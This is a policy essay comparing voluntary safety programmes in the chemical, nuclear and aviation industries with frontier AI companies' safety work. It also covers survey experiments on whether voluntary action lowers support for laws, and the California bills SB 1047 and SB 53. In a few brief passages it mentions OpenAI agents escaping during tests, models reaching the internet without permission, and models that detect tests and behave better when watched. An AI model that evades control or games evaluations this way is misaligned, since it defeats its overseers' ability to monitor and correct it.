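### A voluntary code for chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations write environmental codes for their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. The American chemical industry's association did so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

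The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies had to employ certain specialists and do certain tasks, but they set their own targets. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* pointed out that a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for doing badly.

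King and Lenox checked whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

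After the programme began, companies outside it sped up their yearly emissions cuts by an estimated 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. Members had also started out dirtier than similar companies. Dirty companies generally improved faster than clean ones, presumably because they still had cheap fixes to make, so the members' slow progress looks even worse.

This is good evidence that the code didn't make members improve faster than non-members, but weaker evidence that it held them back. On a second measure, which compared each company with its peers, the gap was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members. The study didn't measure worker accidents or emergency planning, which the code also covered.

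The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so large improvements were possible. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a respected industry code, and once it has joined, it can reduce its efforts. King and Lenox thought the Responsible Care code could act as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike, and AI safety frameworks could do the same. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, included free riding among these problems, since a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation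 without paying to improve it.

By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that required outside verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If that is right, a legal duty to publish data improved a voluntary programme, because nobody could have done the study without the federal database.

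### Planning required by state law

During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. The laws were management-based, like most AI mandates, so each factory reviewed its own production process and set its own goals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to study just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. An earlier version of the analysis estimated that a plant covered by the laws cut its releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than a comparable plant elsewhere.

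It is a little surprising that planning alone would do this. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) points out that a management-based law need not even require companies to carry out their plans. But a manager who has to trace where a solvent goes may discover that the factory is paying both to buy it and to dispose of it, and will then want to use less of it even if the law doesn't require that.

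AI companies will find some inexpensive improvements of this kind. OpenAI, for example, could have improved its chances of catching its escaping agents just by switching on monitors it already had. But much safety work, such as holding a model back for another month of tests, simply costs money. The pollution results may therefore overstate what a duty to plan would achieve in AI. SB 53 partly addresses this limitation by penalising large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

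Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, studied only plants owned by S&P 500 companies, from 1991 to 2001. These plants, too, did more to prevent pollution in states that required planning and reporting. This makes Bennear's result a little more relevant to AI, whose leading developers are also large companies that can afford specialists.

These studies rely on factories' own reports, and a change in reported pollution may not match a change in actual pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A factory that expects a check may report more pollution while emitting less. The states that passed planning laws may also have had stricter inspectors or more determined environmental groups, whose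 effects would be hard to separate from those of the laws.

Still, the contrast with Responsible Care is suggestive. Both programmes asked companies to make plans and let them choose their own targets, and studies of both measured the results with the same federal data in overlapping years. The obvious difference is that only one had the force of law, but the members of a chemical trade association are also not a close match for every kind of factory in 14 states.

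### Promises under inspection

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies lower penalties if they find, disclose and fix their own violations. A company that uses this scheme is in effect promising to police itself. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied when such promises led to better compliance, using data on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

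Plants were more likely to keep their voluntary commitment when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. This is about the most direct evidence for complementarity. Scrutiny of competitors matters too, since a plant manager can more easily justify spending on compliance if rival plants are watched just as closely.

But plants were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises reform under threat of prosecution may only want to avoid being prosecuted. For AI, this favours routine inspection of every leading developer over promises that one developer is pressured to make after an accident.

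Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This is evidence against the hope that voluntary safety work will reform the worst companies. A regulator could reasonably trust a developer with a good record to do more of its own checking, but would need a different approach for one with a bad record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

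The plants chose whether to make the promise, so those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that are hard to measure. Inspectors also find more violations where they look harder, which probably makes closely watched plants look worse than they are. This is therefore unlikely to explain why those plants did better.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. The utilities had good reason to care about one another's mistakes, and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. A second accident could have turned the public against all of them, and federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant causes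 more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other plants, who know from experience which shortcuts operators take and what a badly run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the member companies' chief executives, as a group, how each plant did, so an executive whose plant did badly hears it in front of the others.

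The grade also affects a utility's costs. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges less to insure a well-run plant. If a company ignores both the embarrassment and the premiums, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox reported that INPO had shared its assessments with the NRC twice, and that in one case the agency then ordered a shutdown.

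Each part of this arrangement makes up for a weakness in another. Visiting engineers can spot problems that a government inspector might miss, but they can't close a plant. The insurer can charge badly managed plants more, but it needs someone to identify them. INPO rarely has to ask the NRC to close a plant, because any sensible utility would rather fix the problem quietly than risk a shutdown.

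American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. How much credit INPO deserves is hard to tell because every nuclear utility joined, which left no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor that rarely shuts down earns more money.

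The system has missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it, and the NRC had let the owner delay an inspection by about six weeks. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so outsiders mostly have to rely on assurances from INPO and the NRC that the system works.

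### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. These employees decide on the agency's behalf whether a part or system meets the rules, although the manufacturer pays them. They have far more formal authority than an AI company's safety staff, who don't act for the government. The FAA depends on them because the manufacturers have most of the experts. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

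The FAA used to appoint and supervise the company employees who did certification work on its behalf. Under a system it adopted in 2005, it instead authorises the company, which chooses and manages them. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen people.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, false readings from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know about the plane did not know this. Boeing had a commercial reason to play the system down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

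Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the FAA's representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

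In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities had similarly found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. So the FAA had the power to stop the plane but didn't know what to ask Boeing's representatives, who had the information and reasons to keep quiet.

But another committee, which advised the Transportation Department, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. Flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated certification work to companies, so the crashes are stronger evidence against the way the FAA supervised Boeing than against using company experts at all.

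Congress took roughly that view in December 2020. It kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people companies choose, banned managers from interfering with them, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The changes helped, but in February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

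### Which conditions AI companies meet

The nuclear industry had four advantages that Boeing's representatives mostly lacked. AI companies are somewhere in between.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible outside penalty | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA could refuse approval but lacked key facts | Small fines in California; larger ones possible in Europe |
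| Protection for staff | Federal whistleblower law | Weak until the 2020 reforms | Covers some employees in California, but not contractors |
| Shared exposure to an accident | Shared damages, insurance and reputation | Little; Airbus stood to gain customers | Partly shared reputation |
| Regulator able to check | NRC inspectors based at every plant | Few FAA staff for a very large company | Small offices that depend mostly on company documents |

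The penalties are the easiest of these to change. A $1 million fine under SB 53 wouldn't deter a company from releasing a model it expected to earn billions, but the EU can fine AI developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Export controls like those the American government used against Anthropic are a less useful threat than the NRC's power to close a plant. A threat improves safety work only if good safety work reduces it, and a developer can't make export controls less likely by passing an inspection.

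Offshore oil regulators have given workers a stronger role than AI laws do. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the United States turned the oil industry's recommended safety practices into a legal requirement, as *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes. Companies must have independent auditors review their safety plans, and must let any employee stop work when it is dangerous. In Norway, unions help write each company's safety plan, which doesn't need the regulator's approval. Britain, where 167 workers died in the Piper Alpha accident of 1988, requires the regulator to approve each plan. Researchers did not yet have enough evidence to say which approach works best.

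An AI law could similarly let any evaluator halt a test if a model reached the internet without permission. This might have helped when OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in May 2026, but it would have helped less in June, when the people on call apparently had that power and didn't use it. The right to stop work depends on the judgment of whoever has it, and danger is usually easier to see on an oil rig than in an AI test.

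There are few AI companies, just as there are few nuclear utilities. King and Lenox thought INPO succeeded partly because it had few members and because regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility in Ohio could lend its best engineers to a plant in Georgia without losing customers. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks with an unreleased model, because Anthropic might win business if they found something wrong with it.

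A similar institute for AI would therefore probably need its own permanent inspectors. The industry's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded in 2023 to share safety research and information. It doesn't appear to inspect or grade its members. Even if it did, it would need somebody else to punish them because, as King and Lenox noted, competition law often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another. King has argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often on third parties to check compliance.

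### Measuring safety

The comparison is weakest on measurement. King and Lenox could count pounds of chemicals, INPO could count shutdowns, and everyone agrees on what counts as a plane crash. AI companies have no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Each developer can change its own tests, so a better score may mean an easier test. A model that detects a test might also behave better than usual, a problem that inspectors don't face with a reactor.

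There should be too few catastrophes to learn from by counting them. For the same reason, King and Lenox compared chemical companies by their everyday emissions rather than their major accidents. But a good everyday record can be misleading about the risk of rare disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. An AI company could likewise get very good at making its models refuse rude or mildly dangerous requests and still learn little about whether its agents would escape.

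New Zealand's building rules show the danger of regulating results before anyone knows how to predict them. The country replaced many detailed requirements with performance standards, and builders began using cheaper new materials. Neither builders nor regulators had enough experience with the materials to know that they would let water in, and thousands of homes and larger buildings were at risk of collapse. A law that only required AI models to be safe could fail the same way, with companies and officials both sincerely believing that an unsafe model met the standard.

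Near misses are probably the best place to start. An unplanned reactor shutdown usually means the safety system worked, but a plant that has seven a year is probably doing something wrong. AI companies could count the times an agent got access it wasn't supposed to have, and how long staff took to notice and stop it. They would need common definitions, and a law would probably have to make them report, as one did for toxic chemicals. Somebody would also have to check their logs, or the company that searched hardest for near misses would look the most dangerous.

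## Experiments on whether voluntary action lowers demand for law

Voters, environmental activists and government officials all supported a strict law less when researchers asked them to suppose that every company in an industry had voluntarily agreed to a milder measure. In other experiments, voluntary action by companies barely changed support for a law or even raised it. None of these experiments was about AI, and nobody appears to have published one that varies what people hear about AI companies' safety work.

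Experiments can show more clearly than the history of other industries whether voluntary action by companies lowers support for a law, at least in public opinion. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information about what companies are doing, then compare how many people in each group want a law. History can't settle the question because nobody knows which laws would have passed if companies had done less.

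### Six environmental laws

Three Stanford professors ran the main experiments, reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They tested whether companies could use a modest voluntary programme to prevent a much tougher law, as the models of pre-emptive self-regulation predict.

*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives the experiment's wording for six issues. Respondents read a short case for and against a law and said whether the government should pass it. They then imagined that companies had volunteered for a programme, and answered again. Either all the companies joined or only half did, and the programme was either "shallow" or "deep".

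| Proposed law | Shallow programme | Deep programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
| Make all new cars get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified food | Label it from 2020 | Label it from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides | Train farmers to apply them safely | Also stop selling them for crops that attract bees |
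| Ban plastic food and drink containers | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds are at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut bird deaths by 60% |

One group of 2,374 activists had ties to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity, as members, donors or subscribers to its political alerts. The others had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. Activists' opinions matter out of proportion to their numbers because these are the people who would organise a campaign for a law.

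Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict law. Malhotra (2019) simulated how this could affect the political outcome. The side that wanted regulation won in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company joined a shallow programme, and 4 percent when every company joined a deep one. Programmes that only half the companies joined made little difference.

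These figures are chances of winning, so they don't mean that nearly everyone changed their mind. Suppose support for different laws is spread evenly between 44 and 62 percent, and a law passes if it has more than half. Two-thirds of the laws pass. If voluntary action lowers support for each law by 10 points, only one in nine passes. A moderate change in opinion can decide the result when the two sides are close, but it would matter much less for a law that 80 percent wanted.

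The most surprising result is that, across the six issues, people responded much more to programmes that every company joined, although a programme that only some join can achieve more. If each company's wind turbines kill equally many birds and half the companies cut deaths by 60 percent, total deaths fall by 30 percent, compared with 25 percent under a shallow programme that everyone joins. Malhotra suggested that full participation may make a programme look like a true substitute for regulation. People may also think it unfair that some companies do nothing, and want a law to make them contribute.

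It is less clear how many companies must participate to lower demand for law. A 2017 draft of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined, while the published version says only that the effect was strongest when all of them did. The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the difference between full and half participation. The description of the half-industry programme included the words "Here is a different scenario", which suggests that respondents had already considered the version that everyone joined, and the half-industry programme could have looked worse by comparison.

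Malhotra's conclusion that industry-wide greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look greener than they are, may be effective is a little too strong, because some of the shallow programmes were real improvements. Most consumer goods companies used well under 10 percent recycled material in their packaging, so 30 percent would have been a big change, and only 2 to 3 percent of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing. Other programmes offered little. The promised 40 miles per gallon, for example, was close to the average the law already required. But respondents had to assume that companies would keep their promises, so it's not clear that someone was fooled if they no longer wanted to ban plastic containers after learning that every company would triple its recycled content.

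### When company action makes a law more popular

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announcements by companies can increase public support for legislation. Their two studies dealt with laws that would require a practice companies had adopted, and they gave sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs as examples. They hypothesized that an announcement could either lower support, by persuading people that the private sector was managing the problem, or raise it, by making them notice a problem that needed regulation. The results suggested that the second effect can be stronger, but that this depends on a person's politics.

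A company's announcement can also change what people believe about the problem. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a project on this question and gives the example of a large energy company that publicly recognises climate change. The company's customers and shareholders might become more willing to accept that the climate is changing, and so to support a law.

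The results most likely differ because the laws in one set of experiments went further beyond what companies were doing voluntarily. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about bans and other drastic rules. Once companies have dealt with part of the problem, a ban achieves less but may still be very disruptive, so some people will reasonably stop supporting it. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had chosen to do. If McDonald's can sell cage-free eggs at a profit, a law requiring them looks affordable, and it would mainly affect the companies that haven't changed. DuPont's offer to give up CFCs worked in the same way. But the two sets of experiments also used different issues and questions, so nobody has shown that the strictness of the law explains the contrast.

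Politics may also explain part of it. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. Some read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure. Others read about the companies' voluntary measures, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. A third group read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

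People on the left became less supportive of government intervention after reading about the voluntary measures. People on the right became slightly more supportive, although that change could easily have been chance. Kolcava suggests that people on the right may see a law as a minimum standard that follows voluntary efforts. If so, good publicity for voluntary work could reduce support among a law's usual backers while winning over a few of its usual opponents. The net effect would depend on whose votes the bill needed. These subgroup comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

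People who read the accusation of greenwashing rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. But the accusation hardly changed what they wanted the government to do. Support for making companies publish a report on their progress was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read the companies' claims alone, and support for drastic restrictions didn't change significantly. One possible reason is that many people already wanted strict rules on plastic, which left little room for an increase. Support for making car importers report on their emissions rose most clearly, by 0.27 points.

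This suggests that a watchdog could persuade the public that an AI company's voluntary safety framework is poor and still gain few supporters for a bill. Reporting duties, which are most of what SB 53 imposes, might be an exception.

### Cheap alternatives to a carbon tax

A milder government policy can have the same effect as a company's promise. In six experiments, researchers asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "nudge", a policy that signs households up for renewable energy unless they opt out. They could choose the nudge without giving up the tax.

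In the first experiment, which had just 201 participants, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option and 55 percent did when the nudge was also available. In a repeat with about twice as many participants, support fell less, from 72 to 63 percent, and the fall was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers emphasised that the tax would raise the cost of basic necessities, offering the nudge reduced support from 45 to 26 percent in one experiment but by a much smaller and statistically insignificant amount in another.

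Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent when a nudge to save for retirement replaced the energy nudge, so people weren't simply reluctant to have two policies at once. A nudge seems to have reduced support only when it offered another way to deal with the same problem.

The effect persisted among people with policy expertise. The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Among those asked about the energy policies, 76 percent of those who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first. This fits the Stanford finding that officials respond to voluntary programmes much as voters do. Officials' responses matter for AI because few voters follow the details of an AI bill.

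In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the tax rose from 60 percent to 72 percent, about the same as when people considered the tax first, and the nudge didn't become less popular. So people can support a limited measure and still want a stronger one, provided they know how little the first one does.

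The carbon tax result seems to conflict with the Swiss one, in which learning about greenwashing made little difference. But the carbon tax participants learned how much of the problem would remain, whereas the Swiss article mostly attacked the companies' honesty. Someone who learns that retailers have exaggerated may stop trusting them without concluding that a law would work better, or may decide to buy less plastic. An account of what AI safety teams can't do may therefore affect support for regulation more than an accusation that a company is insincere. Malhotra wanted outside bodies to audit companies' voluntary efforts and report their findings to the public. By this reasoning, such audits would be more useful politically if they described the remaining danger as well as any broken promises.

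### Applying the results to AI

American opinion polls have generally found strong support for mandatory safety testing of powerful AI models and little trust in AI companies to regulate themselves. This distrust should limit how much companies can reassure people. But a poll taken at one moment can't show whether support would have been even higher if the companies had no safety staff. It also doesn't show how much people care, since someone can support mandatory testing when a pollster asks and never think about it when voting.

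In the experiments, researchers told everybody about the voluntary action. Most people have probably never heard of an AI company's safety team, which is less tangible than recycling. If one voter in ten knows about the teams, and knowing lowers support for a law by 10 percentage points, total support falls by only 1 point. Low visibility should therefore keep the effect small among voters, but not among legislators and their staff, who are much more likely to know about the teams because companies tell them.

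Uneven participation should also weaken the effect. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and safety teams at other companies differ in size and influence. In the environmental experiments, a programme did little to reduce demand for a law when half the industry ignored it. People have even more reason to insist that all AI developers participate, because a single careless one could cause a catastrophe.

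However, the industry can look more united than it is. A dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and a legislator who hears only that could reasonably think the whole industry is taking part. The published frameworks would then resemble a broad but shallow programme, which in Malhotra's simulations was almost as good at preventing a law as a deep one. Whether participation weakens or strengthens the effect may depend on whether people hear about the documents or the staff behind them.

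Some AI safety staff say publicly that their employers' products could be catastrophic, whereas the tuna companies in the experiment employed nobody who warned publicly that tuna might go extinct. Such warnings should raise support for a law, because they make the problem look bigger and the voluntary work look less adequate, much as information about the nudge's small effect did for the carbon tax. They are also more believable than most warnings, because they could hurt the company that pays the person giving them. A worried expert inside the company might instead reassure people that somebody responsible is in charge, but this effect seems likely to be weaker if the experts themselves say they need help.

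The environmental results also differ by kind of law. A ban on training more capable models is like the ban on bluefin tuna, and people may be less willing to support it if companies seem to be managing the risk. A law that requires companies to test their models and publish a framework is more like a cage-free egg law. Safety teams show that companies can comply with such a law, so they may leave support for it unchanged or even increase it. Company safety work could therefore shift support from strict laws to modest ones without reducing overall interest in regulation. The public would benefit from that shift if modest laws are enough, but would be worse off if only strict ones would prevent a disaster.

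### An experiment that would help

A survey could test most of this by giving each of five randomly chosen groups a different text of the same length:

1. a neutral description of AI companies and their products
2. the same companies, with the information that all of them employ staff to test their models for serious dangers
3. the second text, except that only half the companies employ such staff
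4. the second text, plus a statement that many of these staff consider the danger serious
5. the second text, plus a statement that executives can overrule the staff

Comparing the first two groups would show whether knowing about safety teams lowers support for a law. Comparing each of the last three with the second would show the effects of uneven participation, staff warnings and the teams' lack of authority. Everyone should read the same short explanation of the risks first. Otherwise the second group might want a law simply because the word "dangers" had alarmed them.

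Respondents would then say, in random order, whether they supported mandatory testing and whether they supported a ban on training more capable models. If the distance between law and practice matters, the second text should reduce support for the ban more than support for testing. The researchers should also offer respondents a chance to write to their representative, since the effort this takes makes it a better measure of how much they care.

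The sample would have to be large. If 60 percent of the first group support mandatory testing, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each of the five groups, or 7,650 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is feasible for an online survey of voters but not for one of legislative staff. For staff, it would make sense to use only the first two texts and look for a larger effect, since detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent would take about 385 people per group.

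Surveying everyone again a month later would be worth the expense, because the effect could fade in the time a bill usually takes to pass. If the effect had disappeared by then, a company would have to keep reminding legislators about its safety team to benefit politically.

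## How companies' safety work figured in the fights over legislation

Supporters of AI safety laws talked about companies' existing safety work more than opponents did. They told California's legislators that a law would mostly require what the leading developers had already promised, and they modelled the central duty of both major bills on the companies' own safety frameworks. Opponents usually said the federal government should act instead, or that nobody knew enough about AI safety to write rules yet. They rarely argued that in-house teams made a law unnecessary. But when legislators softened SB 53 in its last weeks, most of what they removed went beyond what companies were already doing.

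### What to look for

If safety teams served as a reason against a law, we would expect companies to have told legislators that their staff were already managing the danger, or a governor to have cited that work in a veto. If they served as a reason for a law, we would expect someone to have complained that good practice was uneven and unenforceable, or to have cited it as proof that other companies could afford to comply. If they served as a template, the duties in a bill should match documents that companies had already published. One letter can use safety work in all three ways, and Anthropic's letters nearly did.

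Letters are biased evidence because they show only what a lobbyist was willing to sign. Executives may have said "trust our staff" much more often in private meetings. Successive versions of a bill are more reliable because anyone can compare them, but they don't show who asked for each change.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the bill's main duties. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the whole system down. It would then have had to assess the model and withhold it from release if it posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year,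 under standards set by a new state board. If a model caused serious harm, the developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He gave OpenAI much the same answer when it opposed the bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. His description was fair for the safety protocol, but no company had volunteered for yearly audits under rules written by a state board.

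Anthropic used its own safety work to argue both for a law and against a detailed one. In a July 2024 letter to legislators, Anthropic (2024) said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major launches and found it effective and "a reasonable burden" for a company its size. But Anthropic also explained that its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and that the first launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". If the people who wrote the rules had trouble applying them, a new state agency would probably have had more. This was a good argument, but it also served Anthropic's interests, since the company didn't want an agency telling it what to do.

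Anthropic therefore asked the state to require a published safety plan and leave the contents to each company. It also wanted no new agency, no whistleblower protection for contractors, and 15 days rather than 72 hours to report an incident. In exchange, it would accept more liability. Under its proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

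Legislators adopted many but not all of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that some developers still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped developers from making misleading statements about their plans. He also warned that under a law that required only disclosure, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

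OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day. Its list of federal efforts already under way included companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, which it said had "reinforced our existing practices". Of the major companies' letters, this one came closest to offering voluntary work as a reason to oppose the bill. OpenAI mainly argued that national security is a federal responsibility and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts.

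The point about experts was reasonable, but the federal alternative was weak. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and five months later President Trump revoked the executive order that OpenAI had also cited. A company that opposes a state law in favour of a federal law that doesn't exist leaves safety to the companies for now, even if it sincerely wants the federal law.

In June 2024 Meta complained that the California bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placing unrealistic obligations on developers who release their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was almost the opposite of claiming that its own staff had safety under control. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also told the speaker of the California Assembly that safety standards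 and tests for AI were underdeveloped. If the field was that immature, companies' own safety work couldn't have been very reassuring either.

Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about the bill but barely mentioned the whistleblower provisions that protected their own safety staff, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic, which was friendlier to the bill, was the one that asked for narrower protections, because it feared leaks of trade secrets and spurious complaints.

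When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it might miss smaller dangerous models and give the public "a false sense of security". He did not credit companies with managing the risk. His stated reasons are mild evidence against the idea that safety teams persuaded California not to adopt a law, but only mild, because 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition and a governor doesn't have to list every reason for a veto.

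In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" and said the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, did not endorse a bill, but the next bill's slogan came from it. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the principle, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, while public bodies check what the companies claim.

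The working group cited companies' in-house expertise as a reason for disclosure. The more a company's safety staff know, the more the public loses if the company withholds it. The group wrote that frontier developers "possess the most holistic information" about what their models can do, and compared them with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

For the "verify" part, the group wanted outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. It also suggested protecting employees who report a danger in good faith when the company has broken its own safety policy but no law. That suggestion depends on having employees who know the policy and can tell when managers ignore it.

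### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, and his office treated companies' safety work as both a template and a reason for the law. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the press release announcing the changes, the office praised the "industry-leading" safety practices of several Californian developers and said the bill would codify their voluntary commitments.

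A week later, an Assembly committee made the bill tougher. Its amendments, set out in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), added yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits but kept several of the committee's other additions, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The table compares the committee's version with SB 1047, Anthropic's July 2024 requests, and the law Newsom signed.

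| | SB 1047 | Anthropic's requests, July 2024 | SB 53, late July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | No request | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New state board for frontier AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 to 30% of computing cost | No figure | $10 million | $1 million |
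| Liability tied to the safety plan | Yes | Yes | No | No |

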